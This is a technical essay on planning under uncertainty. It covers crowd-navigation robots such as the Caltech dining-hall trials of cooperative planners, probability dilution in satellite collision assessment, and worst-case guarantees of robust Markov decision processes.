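Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested these planners at lunchtime in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). A wheeled robot had to travel six metres through a 20-square-metre area between the food counters. The diners were unscripted, although signs at the doors warned them about the robot. Ceiling cameras tracked the crowd, and the planners received the positions of the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Over about three months, the team attempted around 800 runs and collected data on 488.

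The non-cooperative planner forecast each person's path in the same detailed way as multiple-goal IGP, but without the interaction term. The much simpler reactive planner drove the robot straight towards the goal at the highest speed with an acceptable collision risk, looking half a second ahead, about the time the robot needed to stop. As a benchmark, six people also took turns steering the robot by remote control.

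| Who or what steered | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative planner | 126 | 80 (63%) |
| Basic IGP | 89 | 25 (28%) |
| Multiple-goal IGP | 108 | 21 (19%) |
| Reactive planner | 80 | none, by design |
| Human by remote control | 85 | none, by definition |

The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in more than half of its runs once density reached 0.3 people per square metre, or about six people in the test area. Multiple-goal IGP was unsafe in less than 30 percent of its runs up to 0.65 people per square metre, and at most densities it was nearly as fast as the human drivers. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where diners stood almost shoulder to shoulder, the three planners that had unsafe runs usually failed.

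Both planners without a model of cooperation had trouble in crowds, but in very different ways. The reactive planner slowed to a crawl as the crowd thickened and stopped above 0.55 people per square metre. It then waited until enough diners had left, and nobody had to intervene.

The non-cooperative planner was free to steer, and when it found no path through the middle of the room, it often sent the robot creeping along the edge. The robot couldn't steer precisely enough to stay clear of the walls, so the operator had to stop it. In one run that Trautman describes, it hit a wall while making way for people. The usual definition of the freezing robot problem covers both freezing in place and evasive manoeuvres, but in the cafeteria only the manoeuvres that the planner chose to avoid people were dangerous.

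Standing still was fairly harmless in the dining hall because everything around the robot moved at walking pace or slower, unlike the traffic around a stalled robotaxi. But the trial measured emergency stops and travel times, so we don't know how many diners had to squeeze past the stalled robot or bumped into each other doing so.

Trautman and colleagues also noticed that people find a motionless robot hard to interpret, because it could be switched off or waiting for them to pass. The IGP robots kept turning on the spot while they looked for a way through, which made it clearer that they were trying to move. One diner stayed in front of the robot as it turned, and the two went round together. The team called this the "robot dance".

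### How strong is the evidence from the trial?

A run usually counted as unsafe because the operator expected a collision, and nobody knows how many of those collisions would have happened. The operator walked within a few metres of the robot and pressed the emergency stop if it came within a metre of a wall or a person and neither side seemed to be making progress towards avoiding a collision. At 0.55 people per square metre, a randomly scattered crowd puts one or two people within a metre of the robot at any moment, so the result often depended on the operator's judgement about progress.

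That operator was Trautman, who had designed the cooperative method and knew which planner was running. He tried to behave the same way on every run. According to the thesis, having a person so close to the robot probably affected the crowd. This matters most for the IGP planners, because diners may have made room for Trautman as he followed the robot.

The non-cooperative planner had a larger share of its runs in dense crowds than the IGP planners did, so the raw percentages overstate its disadvantage. If the IGP planners had faced the same mix of densities, with their actual failure rate at each density, multiple-goal IGP would have been unsafe in about 32 percent of runs and basic IGP in about 42 percent, compared with 63 percent for the non-cooperative planner. The best planner's advantage shrinks from a factor of more than three to a factor of two, which is still large, though some densities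 had only a handful of runs.

Speed is harder to compare because only completed runs have a finishing time. The non-cooperative planner looked fairly fast, but it mostly completed runs in which the crowd happened to leave an opening.

The trial is good evidence that modelling cooperation helps. Basic IGP had cruder forecasts of each individual than the non-cooperative planner and still did better, as Trautman's argument predicts. The trial is weaker evidence about inflated uncertainty, because the team never tested the same planner with only the covariance changed. The planners also chose their paths differently. The non-cooperative one traded off travel time against safety, while IGP followed the most probable joint path.

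The reactive planner got stuck because people were close and it could only drive straight ahead. Rapidly growing uncertainty doesn't explain its stalls, because it looked only half a second ahead, when the predicted spread is still small (16 centimetres in the example above).

### What if people don't make room?

A planner that relies on people to cooperate risks their safety. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017), a robot is overcautious if it expects too little cooperation and overaggressive if it expects too much. If 95 people in 100 step aside for a robot, a planner that assumes everyone will do so will steer towards a collision with each of the other five and has to detect the error in time to avoid them. Those five are likely to include people who can't see the robot or can't move quickly, so the remaining risk falls on the people least able to protect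 themselves.

*Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) tries to address this with game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. A pure-strategy equilibrium assigns each person one definite action, which the paper calls "too assertive" given how unpredictable people are. A mixed-strategy equilibrium assigns probabilities to several actions, so the robot can expect somebody to step left while allowing for the chance that they won't.

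People also have to notice the robot before they can make room for it. An early version of the Caltech robot had a single camera arm with a laptop on its back, and diners hardly noticed it in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre. The team built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face. The 19 percent figure therefore applies to a conspicuous robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second. It could stop in half a second, travelling at most 15 centimetres. If the robot wrongly predicts that someone will step aside, it can usually correct the mistake at that speed, but a car at 30 km/h travels more than four metres in half a second.

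Some of the later evidence on yielding is a poor guide to how often people yield unprompted. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) reports 200 trials in which a robot and a pedestrian moved towards each other along a corridor 3.2 metres wide. The ten participants were all men, about 23 years old on average, who said they trusted mobile robots. The experimenters asked them to react to the robot as they would to a bicycle on a pavement. This is a reasonable way to compare planners when both sides avoid each other, but it doesn't test how a distracted commuter or a small child would react.

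### Tests against recorded walkers

Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, introduced a faster version of the method, first order interacting Gaussian processes (foIGP). They tested it on recordings of real pedestrians. For each run, they removed one person, gave the planner that person's start and end points, and compared its path with the one the person had taken. The table covers 181 runs of about ten metres. The 21-centimetre threshold is based on the closest that two people passed each other in the recordings.

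| Walker or planner | Came within 21 cm of someone | Path over 25% longer than the human's |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 0% | – |
| foIGP | 5% | 1% |
| Cooperative model with random search | 17% | 62% |
| Dynamic window | 24% | 48% |
| SARL, a learned planner | 17% | 1% |

The dynamic window planner belongs to the same family as the reactive planner in the cafeteria, but it could steer. It took long detours to avoid congestion and still came dangerously close to people more often than any other planner. The cooperative model with random search had a similar problem. It used the interaction idea but only picked the best of 100,000 random combinations of paths, and it rarely found one in which everybody made room. Trautman and Patel attribute this to evasive action, which can itself force collisions in a crowd, much as the wall-hugging did at Caltech. In 61 longer runs, every planner came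 too close more often, with foIGP at 8 percent and the dynamic window planner at 32 percent.

There was always at least one way through the recorded crowd, because it had already made room for the person whom Trautman and Patel removed, although a cooperative planner still seems to be at a disadvantage when people can't react to the robot. The test can't show whether a live crowd would also make room for a robot. Trautman and Patel say that such tests can rule a planner out but can't show that it will work in the real world.

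They trust simulated crowds even less, because simulated people make way too readily. The random-search planner had no collisions in one popular simulator, and SARL's developers had also reported none for SARL. But when tested with recorded walkers, each system came within 21 centimetres of someone in 17 percent of runs.

foIGP also gives covariance an unusual meaning. A wide spread around a person's predicted path counts as flexibility, or willingness to compromise. An engineer who enlarged the covariance as a precaution would thus be telling the planner that people are readier to step aside. The same numbers affect how much distance the planner tries to keep, so the overall effect isn't obvious, but it would be wrong to assume that a larger covariance makes this planner more careful. Trautman and Patel call their model of flexibility "impoverished".

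### Denser crowds than the planner has seen

Engineers now often train crowd planners by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions. A planner's caution depends on the crowd it trained with. When Trautman and Patel trained SARL, the learned planner in the table above, in a simulated corridor with 15 people, it froze. Its path was more than 25 percent longer than the human's in 71 percent of runs, and almost 24 times as long in the worst case. When trained with only five people, it came within 21 centimetres of somebody in 21 percent of runs. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) likewise found that planners trained in sparse crowds did considerably worse in dense ones.

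Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tested this more systematically. They trained planners with 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a square arena three metres wide, then raised the number to 21, or 2.33 people per square metre. That is more than twice the density of the fullest cafeteria crowds. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without touching anyone, over 500 attempts at each density.

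| Planner | 11 pedestrians | 21 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' planner | 96% | 86% |
| ORCA | 95% | 75% |
| DS-RNN, a learned planner | 44% | 12% |
| SARL | 47% | 10% |

ORCA is a geometric method that picks a velocity by assuming that both sides will share the work of avoiding each other. It also had everyone's exact position and velocity, yet it froze more and more as the crowd grew, because at high densities there may be no collision-free velocity. Modeling cooperation therefore isn't enough to prevent freezing. The new planner stood still less than 1 percent of the time.

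During training, the planner loses points for getting too close to people. In a dense crowd these penalties add up until they outweigh the reward for reaching the goal, so Zhang and colleagues shrink the penalties as more people gather round the robot. With 21 pedestrians, this raised the success rate from 80 to 86 percent. Less caution per person went with fewer failures, but the gain could be partly luck, because the result without the adjustment varied by about seven points between training runs.

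The format of the planner's input had a much larger effect. The input has a fixed number of slots for nearby pedestrians, and some stay empty throughout training. If a denser crowd fills those slots, the planner receives input it never learned to handle, and success with 21 pedestrians falls to 2 percent. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by always keeping the surplus slots empty. Wider safety margins would not have fixed this kind of failure.

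Even in the best result, the robot collided or failed to arrive on about one trip in seven, and the pedestrians in these tests followed programmed rules. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) also warns that test artefacts can make learned planners look more aware of the crowd than they are.

*HiCrowd* (2026) describes a robot that relies less on people stepping aside. It looks for people already going its way and follows them, so they clear the path as they move. In tests with recorded and synthetic crowds, robots using other planners got stuck when many people came towards them, and then froze or moved abruptly. HiCrowd's robot froze much less, and it got through a dense crowd of real pedestrians without retraining.

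## Can a larger stated uncertainty make a collision look less likely?

In a dense crowd, a wider forecast usually makes a robot more cautious. But if a system acts only when the computed probability of a collision passes a limit, a wider forecast can keep it from acting. This is because, past a certain point, the computed probability falls as the stated position uncertainty grows, an effect engineers call probability dilution. It is best documented in spaceflight, where operators have to decide whether to move a satellite out of the way.

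A conjunction is a predicted close pass between a satellite and another object, such as debris. The two usually pass so fast that their paths are almost straight during the encounter, so analysts can work in a plane at right angles to the relative motion. In that plane, d is the predicted distance between the two centres, r is the combined radius of the objects, and σ is the standard deviation of the prediction error in each direction. The objects collide if the true distance is less than r, so the collision probability is the share of the bell-shaped error distribution that lies inside a circle of radius r.

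If σ is the same in both directions and much larger than r, the distribution is nearly flat across that circle. Multiplying its height there by the circle's area, πr², gives

P ≈ (r²/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

As σ grows, the exponential rises because larger errors make it more plausible that a predicted miss is really a hit, while the fraction in front shrinks because the same total probability is spread over a larger area. Setting the derivative to zero shows that P peaks at σ = d/√2.

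For r = 10 metres and d = 200 metres, P is about 7 in a million when σ is 50 metres, 900 in a million at 141 metres and 50 in a million at 1,000 metres. Operators typically act at 100 in a million, according to *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, a 2019 study by Hejduk, Snow and Newman from NASA's collision-avoidance programme. Under that rule, an operator would move the satellite when σ is 141 metres but not when it is 1,000, although the predicted miss distance is the same.

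Inflating the uncertainty can therefore cancel a manoeuvre. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) report in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* that organisations supplying tracking data often want to make their covariances more conservative. Suppose the correct σ is 400 metres, which gives a collision probability of 2.8 in 10,000. If the supplier multiplies the covariance by four, σ doubles to 800 metres, the probability drops to 0.8 in 10,000, and the satellite does not manoeuvre.

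The same curve explains why the computed risk of a collision sometimes rises and then falls. A week before a close pass, σ is large and P is low. As new tracking data shrink σ, P rises to its peak and then usually drops sharply. Carpenter and colleagues cite the asteroid 2024 YR4, whose computed risk to Earth followed this pattern.

### How often would the alarm miss a real collision?

*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) calculates how often tracking errors would keep the computed collision probability below the operator's alarm threshold, T, when two satellites really are about to collide. In a head-on collision between small objects, the true miss distance is zero, so the exponential in the formula is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The alarm therefore fails in a fraction 2Tσ²/r² of cases, up to a maximum of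 1.

The table uses r = 10 metres and a threshold of 1 in 10,000. The middle column comes from solving the formula for d.

| Stated spread σ | Operator moves if the predicted miss is below | Head-on collisions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 163 m | 0.5% |
| 100 m | 280 m | 2% |
| 200 m | 450 m | 8% |
| 400 m | 604 m | 32% |
| 600 m | 486 m | 72% |
| 700 m | 141 m | 98% |
| Over 707 m | never moves | 100% |

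Carpenter and colleagues simulated the case in the second row with 10,000 predictions and also found that 2 percent fell below the threshold. An operator who took "1 in 10,000" to be the chance of missing a collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

Balch and colleagues give similar results for a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, above which NASA treated a conjunction as high risk. The alarm detects 91 percent of head-on collisions when σ is ten times the combined radius, 65 percent when it is twenty times, and none when it is more than about 34 times the combined radius. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, that limit is 170 metres, and the uncertainties in such predictions are usually hundreds of metres.

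These figures assume that the stated σ matches the real errors, so they show the effect of poor data, not padding. Padding good data can help at first, though it causes more false alarms. With real errors of 100 metres and a stated σ of 200, the operator moves for any predicted miss under 450 metres and overlooks only about 1 head-on collision in 24,000, compared with 1 in 50 when the stated σ is accurate. But with a stated σ of 800 metres, the operator overlooks every collision. Padding is most dangerous when the data are already poor. If the real errors are 400 metres, doubling the stated σ to 800 raises the share of missed head-on collisions from 32 to 100 percent.

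### What does the false confidence theorem prove?

Balch and colleagues explain the missed collisions with a general result about methods that turn data into a probability density over a fixed but unknown quantity. Under mild conditions, for any degree of belief short of certainty and any frequency below 100%, there is some false statement to which the method will assign at least that much belief at least that often.

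The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the method almost never gives it more than a tiny probability. The method therefore almost always gives nearly all the probability to the false statement that the true value lies outside the region. For example, if someone is exactly 170 centimetres tall and the tape is accurate to about a centimetre, almost any measurement will make it look nearly certain that their height is not within a thousandth of a millimetre of 170 centimetres.

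Balch and colleagues accept that nobody would deliberately ask whether a height falls within such a tiny interval. The theorem proves that badly affected statements always exist, but not that "these satellites will miss each other" is one of them, so the calculations of missed collisions matter more in practice. It also doesn't prove that low collision probabilities are wrong on average.

*Confidence distributions* also cast doubt on the link between the theorem and dilution. They resemble probability distributions, but their intervals contain the true value at the rate given by their confidence level. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, simulated two satellites that only just collide. As the noise grew, the usual calculation gave more and more confidence in a miss, while the confidence distribution gave more than 95 percent confidence in a miss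 only 5 percent of the time. *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025) argues from such results that a method can avoid dilution without ruling out false confidence in every possible statement.

### The case for trusting a low probability

A Bayesian can accept all this arithmetic and still say that a low probability is correct when we know little. Hejduk and colleagues compare the situation to a large car park. If we know only that two cars are somewhere in it, they probably aren't next to each other, even though we have no evidence that they are far apart.

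The table of missed collisions covers only satellites that are going to collide, but an operator doesn't know in advance which ones will. Suppose the computed probability is 1 in 20,000 and the assumptions behind it hold. About 1 in 20,000 such encounters will then end in a collision, and the alarm will miss all of those collisions. An operator who can make only a few manoeuvres may reasonably care more about how rare the collisions are than about the alarm missing them.

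One of those assumptions is that every relative position was equally likely before any tracking. Balch and colleagues doubt that anyone can supply a realistic alternative based on how often orbits bring objects together. Carpenter and colleagues limited the possible positions to the region that analysts search for close passes, and this usually changed the result very little. The Bayesian reply is therefore fairly strong when the data are reported honestly.

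Padding σ is still unjustified, because a padded σ no longer describes what the operator knows. In the example with an honest σ of 400 metres, the Bayesian probability of a collision is 2.8 in 10,000, and the operator should move. The figure of 0.8 in 10,000 would be right only for an operator with worse data.

You also can't tell from a low probability whether another measurement would help. Balch and colleagues describe a tumbling satellite on a collision course, with a faulty thruster that fires in a random direction. A stronger random push really does make a collision less likely, but a noisier radar doesn't change the danger. If the radar is noisy and there are several days to spare, they recommend collecting more data before deciding whether to move the satellite.

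### What would a more cautious rule cost?

One remedy is to shrink the covariance in the calculation until P peaks, then compare that peak with the usual threshold. In the example with d = 200 metres, the peak is 9 in 10,000, so the operator would move even when σ is 1,000 metres. The method assumes that better tracking would leave the predicted miss distance and the shape of the covariance unchanged, which Hejduk and colleagues say rarely happens.

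Balch and colleagues prefer to draw a confidence region around each object's predicted position and move whenever the two regions come within the objects' combined radius of each other. Greater uncertainty enlarges the regions, so it can never cancel a warning. If the error model is right and each region has 99.9 percent confidence, operators would miss at most about 0.2 percent of impending collisions.

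Hejduk and colleagues tested both ideas on about 11,000 close passes involving twelve NASA satellites in 2017 and 2018. The table counts the cases on the falling side of the probability curve that would have warranted a manoeuvre. The last column uses a single 95 percent region for the relative position of the two objects.

| Time before closest approach | Ordinary probability | Maximum probability | Overlap with confidence region |
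|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |

Using the maximum probability roughly doubles the number of manoeuvres in these cases, and using the overlap rule multiplies it by six to ten. Each manoeuvre can interrupt scientific work and risks a stuck thruster. NASA's analysts therefore recommend treating a diluted probability like any other. They add that about 95 percent of potentially mission-ending collisions involve debris too small to track, so operators already accept much more risk than these ambiguous cases add.

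The comparison with untracked debris is weak, because a danger that operators cannot avoid is no reason to accept one that they can. A better argument for accepting the risk is the number of extra manoeuvres needed to avoid it. Two days ahead, the overlap rule adds 316 manoeuvres, each to avoid a collision with a computed probability below 1 in 10,000. If those probabilities are right, all 316 would prevent fewer than 0.032 collisions on average. They could still be worthwhile if a collision is bad enough, and the loss has to include the danger its debris would pose to other operators' satellites.

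Balch and colleagues call NASA's position an "ill-advised tolerance to blind risk", but concede that current tracking may not allow an acceptable balance between collisions and manoeuvres. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. NASA's analysts are defending their own programme's practice, and Balch's company has developed a proprietary algorithm for computing collision risk.

### Testing the miss distance instead

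Work published in 2025 replaces the collision probability with a different question. If the objects really were on a collision course, how often would tracking errors produce a predicted miss at least this large? For small objects and equal spread in both directions, the answer is approximately

p = exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here p is the collision probability without the factor r²/2σ², which causes the dilution. At a predicted miss of 200 metres, p is 0.0003 when σ is 50 metres, 0.37 at 141 metres and 0.98 at 1,000 metres. The last figure means that the data give almost no reason to rule out a collision, not that a collision is 98 percent likely.

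Carpenter and colleagues compared the two measures on 19,317 encounters, altering each to create one hit and one miss. When the hits and misses were hard to tell apart, the new measure caught more collisions for the same number of false alarms. But half of these artificial cases were collisions, which are extremely rare in real encounters.

*Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses NASA data on 76,225 real conjunctions, taken about 12 hours before closest approach. The usual collision probability reached 1 in 10,000 in 315 of them. Applying the same numerical threshold to p flagged 11,576, nearly 37 times as many. Raising the threshold for p to 0.1 cut the number to 5,246, but 79 of the original 315 no longer triggered an alarm. None of the conjunctions ended in a collision, so we can't tell from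 the data which alarms were worth having.

Better tracking would help more than a new threshold. When Elkantassi and colleagues shrank every covariance to a hundredth of its size, the number flagged at the stricter threshold fell from 11,576 to 1,791. Actual improvements in tracking would also change the predicted positions, but they would clearly still reduce the number flagged.

### Which robots and cars have the same problem?

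Any planner that accepts a path when its integrated collision probability is low enough can suffer from dilution. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) limits this probability over the whole planned trajectory of a robot among other road users. *RADIUS* (2023) overestimates the collision risk by design before comparing it with a limit. This guards against errors in the calculation, but it can't correct a position forecast that is too wide.

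The pedestrian forecast in the section on crowds shows how this could happen on the ground. After three seconds, its standard deviation was 1.13 metres. Suppose the robot and the person have a combined radius of half a metre, and the planner allows a collision probability of up to 5 percent at each moment. Driving straight through the person's most likely position would carry a 9 percent risk, so the planner would reject the path. If an engineer quadruples the covariance, the computed risk falls to 2.4 percent and the planner accepts the path. New measurements may reveal the danger later, when the robot has less room to stop.

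When the stated uncertainty is smaller, increasing it raises the computed collision probability, as an engineer would expect. In an example from *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023), greater uncertainty about a robot's position raised that probability from 4.6 to 8.2 percent. A team that ran a few tests only in this range could wrongly conclude that overstating uncertainty always makes the robot more careful.

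Planners that keep clear of a confidence region don't have this problem. *Probabilistic Collision Constraint for Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2021) describes one approach that enlarges the obstacles. Arul, Park and colleagues, in *Unconstrained Model Predictive Control for Robot Navigation under Uncertainty*, cite another that enlarges the robot by three standard deviations. Shah and colleagues' simulated car likewise had to stay outside an ellipse around the other vehicle. More uncertainty always leaves such a planner less space, so it typically fails by finding no path at all.

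Arul and colleagues started with a planner that avoids dilution for another reason. Its risk score is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is now the gap to the nearest obstacle, so the score rises towards 100 percent as the uncertainty σ grows. Their robot hesitated to enter a passage between a wall and a couch. They changed the formula so that, with the settings in that test, the score levels off at about 18 percent for all but the smallest gaps, and the robot drove through. In a simulated corridor, stronger versions of the change made the robot faster but took it closer to the walls. It also reached its goal slightly less often until they delayed the point at which the change took effect.

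## What do plans made for the worst case guarantee?

A planner that compares one collision probability with a limit can become less careful when an engineer overstates the uncertainty. Planning for the worst case across a set of models, called an ambiguity set, avoids this problem. A larger set still contains every model in the smaller one, so enlarging it can never make a plan's worst case look better. But it can lead the planner to accept much worse results in the likely models for a small gain in an unlikely one.

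The calculation starts from a Markov decision process, in which action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and earns a reward r(s, a, s′), which is negative if something bad happens. A policy π specifies which action to take in each situation. Its value under a model P is the average total reward it will collect, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

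Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An ordinary planner looks for the policy with the highest value under the nominal model. A robust planner has an ambiguity set U and looks for the policy that achieves

V* = max over π of min over P in U of V(π, P)

A worst-case planner scores each policy under whichever model in the set U is worst for that policy, then picks the policy with the best score.

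If the true model is in U, this policy's average reward will be at least V*, and no other policy can guarantee a higher average across U. The guarantee concerns averages, so a policy with a worst-case crash risk of 2 percent can still crash on its first trip. It doesn't cover harm that the designers left out of the reward, or losses in models outside U. Another policy may also do far better under the nominal model.

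Designers usually build U around an estimate from data, so they can't be sure that it contains the true model. Grand-Clément's lecture notes show that the policy is at least as likely to do as well as V* or better as U is to contain the true model. If U contains the true model 95 percent of the time, the policy therefore does at least as well as V* at least 95 percent of the time.

### Working backwards from the worst case

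Comparing every policy under every model would take far too long. The usual shortcut is the robust Bellman equation, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The set U(s, a) contains the possible probabilities for what happens after action a in state s. Software can start with any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1 percent of its starting size within 44 rounds.

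Researchers have studied robust MDPs since the 1970s, but much of the current method goes back to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026), these papers covered sets in which the worst probabilities for each state-action pair don't depend on those for any other pair. For such sets, the Bellman equation gives the right answer, and some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state.

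### A dark junction

Suppose a self-driving car reaches a junction where the traffic lights have failed, as they did in parts of San Francisco in December 2025. It can cross immediately or wait in its lane for nine steps until a police officer arrives and makes the crossing safe. The nominal model gives a crash risk of 0.001 for crossing immediately, but the ambiguity set allows up to 0.02. Waiting carries a risk of 0.002 per step in every model, because another vehicle might hit the stationary car. Over nine steps, the total risk is 1 − 0.998⁹, or about 0.0179.

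| Action | Crash risk, nominal model | Crash risk, worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Cross now | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Wait nine steps | 0.0179 | 0.0179 |

The robust plan is to wait, because its worst-case risk is 0.0179, compared with 0.02 for the alternative. Waiting lowers the risk by 0.0021 if the worst model is true and raises it by 0.0169 if the nominal model is true. By the same reasoning as for braking, waiting reduces the overall risk only if the worst model is at least 89 percent likely. Waiting is still the right answer to the engineer's question about the worst case, but it's a bad plan for anyone who thinks the nominal model is probably about right.

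The result is also fragile. If the officer needed eleven steps to arrive, waiting would carry a risk of 0.0218, and the robust plan would be to cross immediately. The same is true if the engineer allows that the risk of standing in the lane could be as high as 0.005 per step. The worst case for waiting is then 0.0441, more than twice the worst case for crossing. Waiting is the robust plan only because the engineer allowed for error in the risk of crossing but treated the risk of waiting as known.

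Leaving people out of the reward can have a similar effect. Suppose the stationary car also blocks an ambulance route, which adds harm equivalent to a crash risk of 0.0005 per step. The harm from waiting is then 0.0223, and the robust plan is to cross. A planner whose reward counts only its own collisions would keep waiting, and its guarantee would still be formally correct.

Waiting looks much better if the possible danger is larger. If the worst model put the risk of crossing at 0.1, waiting would save 0.0821 if that model were true, and would be worthwhile if the model were at least 17 percent likely to be true. An engineer with good reason to suspect a tenfold or hundredfold error could reasonably choose the robust plan.

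### One storm in two places

The Bellman equation finds the worst case separately at each state, so it can combine dangers that could never occur together. Suppose an automated lorry can either drive through the north of a region and then the south, or take a detour with a known crash risk of 0.03. Exactly one storm will hit, in either the north or the south, and it will add a crash risk of 0.02 there.

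The road through both areas has a risk of 0.02 wherever the storm goes. But the planner works backwards, first assuming a storm in the south and then another in the north. This gives a worst case of 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04, so the lorry takes the detour, which has a risk of 0.03. The detour is riskier in every model the engineer considered possible, because the forecast rules out a second storm.

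Rectangularity is the assumption that allows these separate worst cases. A set of models is sa-rectangular if the worst probabilities can be chosen independently for each state and action. It is s-rectangular if they can be chosen independently for each state but may be linked across the actions available in that state. In the storm example, the true set contains two models, "storm in the north" and "storm in the south". The smallest rectangular set containing both also includes a model with both storms and a model with neither.

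Linking the uncertainty about different actions within a state removes some of the excess caution. Suppose an obstacle blocks one of two lanes, the planner doesn't know which, and the obstacle adds a risk of 0.02 in that lane. A third option has a known risk of 0.015. With an sa-rectangular set, each lane has a worst case of 0.02, so the planner takes the third option. An s-rectangular set can include the constraint that only one lane is blocked. A car that picks its lane by tossing a coin then has a risk of 0.01 whichever lane is blocked.

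Ho and colleagues write that s-rectangular sets typically perform better for this reason, for example when the set comes from data. But the coin toss helps only if the engineer doesn't know which lane is more likely to be blocked. If both lanes are equally likely to be blocked, always taking the left lane has the same average risk of 0.01. Grand-Clément adds that random decisions can be hard to explain to practitioners, for example when a policy chooses medical treatments.

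Engineers accept rectangularity mainly because the alternatives are hard to compute. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which also assumes s-rectangular sets, cites earlier work showing that finding robust policies for general sets is NP-hard, even when the sets are convex. No known method for solving NP-hard problems stays fast as the problems grow. Even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard.

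Grand-Clément also proves that the Bellman equation gives the right worst-case value for every reward function only if the set is s-rectangular once mixtures of its models are included. For any other set, the equation gives the wrong value for some reward functions, as it does with the lorry. Computing time is much less of an obstacle for s-rectangular sets than it used to be. Ho and colleagues' 2026 algorithms solve common versions of these problems several orders of magnitude faster than commercial software, and often take only slightly longer than solving an ordinary MDP.

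### Can linked models reduce the excess caution?

One remedy is to limit how often the probabilities can depart from the nominal model. Grand-Clément describes a model called "lightning does not strike twice", which allows at most k such departures during a trip. The planner adds the number of departures so far to the state. It can then use a Bellman equation again, because the enlarged state contains everything about the past that affects which departures are still possible.

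With k = 1, this solves the lorry's problem. If the storm is in the north, it adds 0.02 there and nothing in the south. If the north is calm, the storm can still add 0.02 in the south. The worst case is 0.02 either way, so the lorry takes the direct road. A more general version, k-rectangularity, applies when events so far can leave at most k different sets of possible models for the rest of the trip.

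The planner has to know how many departures have already occurred. This is easy with a storm, which the lorry can detect, but much harder at a junction, where the planner can't tell from a crash whether the risk was unusually high or the car was unlucky. The limit is also an assumption that could be wrong. If two storms arrive, the direct road has a risk of about 0.04 and the detour would have been safer.

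Another remedy for unrealistic worst cases links states through shared causes, such as rain that makes several roads slippery at once. In a factor model, each transition probability is a fixed mixture of a few underlying distributions, which can vary separately. But Grand-Clément shows that if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst-case value as with the corresponding sa-rectangular set, so linking the states doesn't make the worst case any milder. If the reward does depend on the next state, finding the worst case can be NP-hard even with only one factor.

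Statistical estimates link the models too. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives the example of a joint confidence region, in which a large error in one probability leaves less room for errors in the others. A rectangular set ignores this link and can greatly exaggerate the total risk. Suppose a route has ten junctions, and the estimated risk at each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. To be 95 percent confident that all ten true risks are within their margins, an engineer needs a margin of about 2.57s at each junction, or 25.7s in total.

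But errors at different junctions partly cancel, so a margin of 5.2s on the total risk gives 95 percent confidence for a route chosen in advance. The rectangular margin is about five times as large as necessary. The theorem guarantees "at least" the stated confidence, so a set can satisfy it and still be far too large for its purpose.

### A worst case that leaves nothing to learn

Robust plans can also undervalue learning from past results. In the toy problem from the first section, one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Suppose p is either 0 or 1. A policy that can't depend on past results does best by tossing a coin, which earns half the possible reward. A policy that switches after a bad result earns all the possible reward after the first trip. With γ = 0.9, the worst-case values of the two policies are 2.37 and 4.29, out of a possible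 4.74.

Now the engineer adds every value of p between 0 and 1 to the set. In the new worst case p is one half, so both actions are equally good and there is nothing to learn. The guarantee falls back to 2.37, which a coin toss at every visit achieves. Learning from the first trip would still help if p were near 0 or 1, but it no longer improves the guarantee.

Wang and Si study systems that run indefinitely under one unknown model from the set. They measure regret, the gap between the reward a policy collects and what the best policy for the true model would have earned. They prove that a learning policy is robust-optimal in the long run if its total regret grows more slowly than time. If regret grows with the square root of time, for example, the total might rise from 100 units after 10,000 steps to 1,000 after a million, while the average per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

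That total can matter a lot when each unit of loss is an injury. Wang and Si show that policies with the best possible long-run average can do arbitrarily badly early on. They therefore design a policy that starts with the best plan for the worst model and continuously tests that model against the data. If the data contradict the model, the policy switches to learning for a while. Its expected shortfall stays within a fixed bound instead of growing over time.

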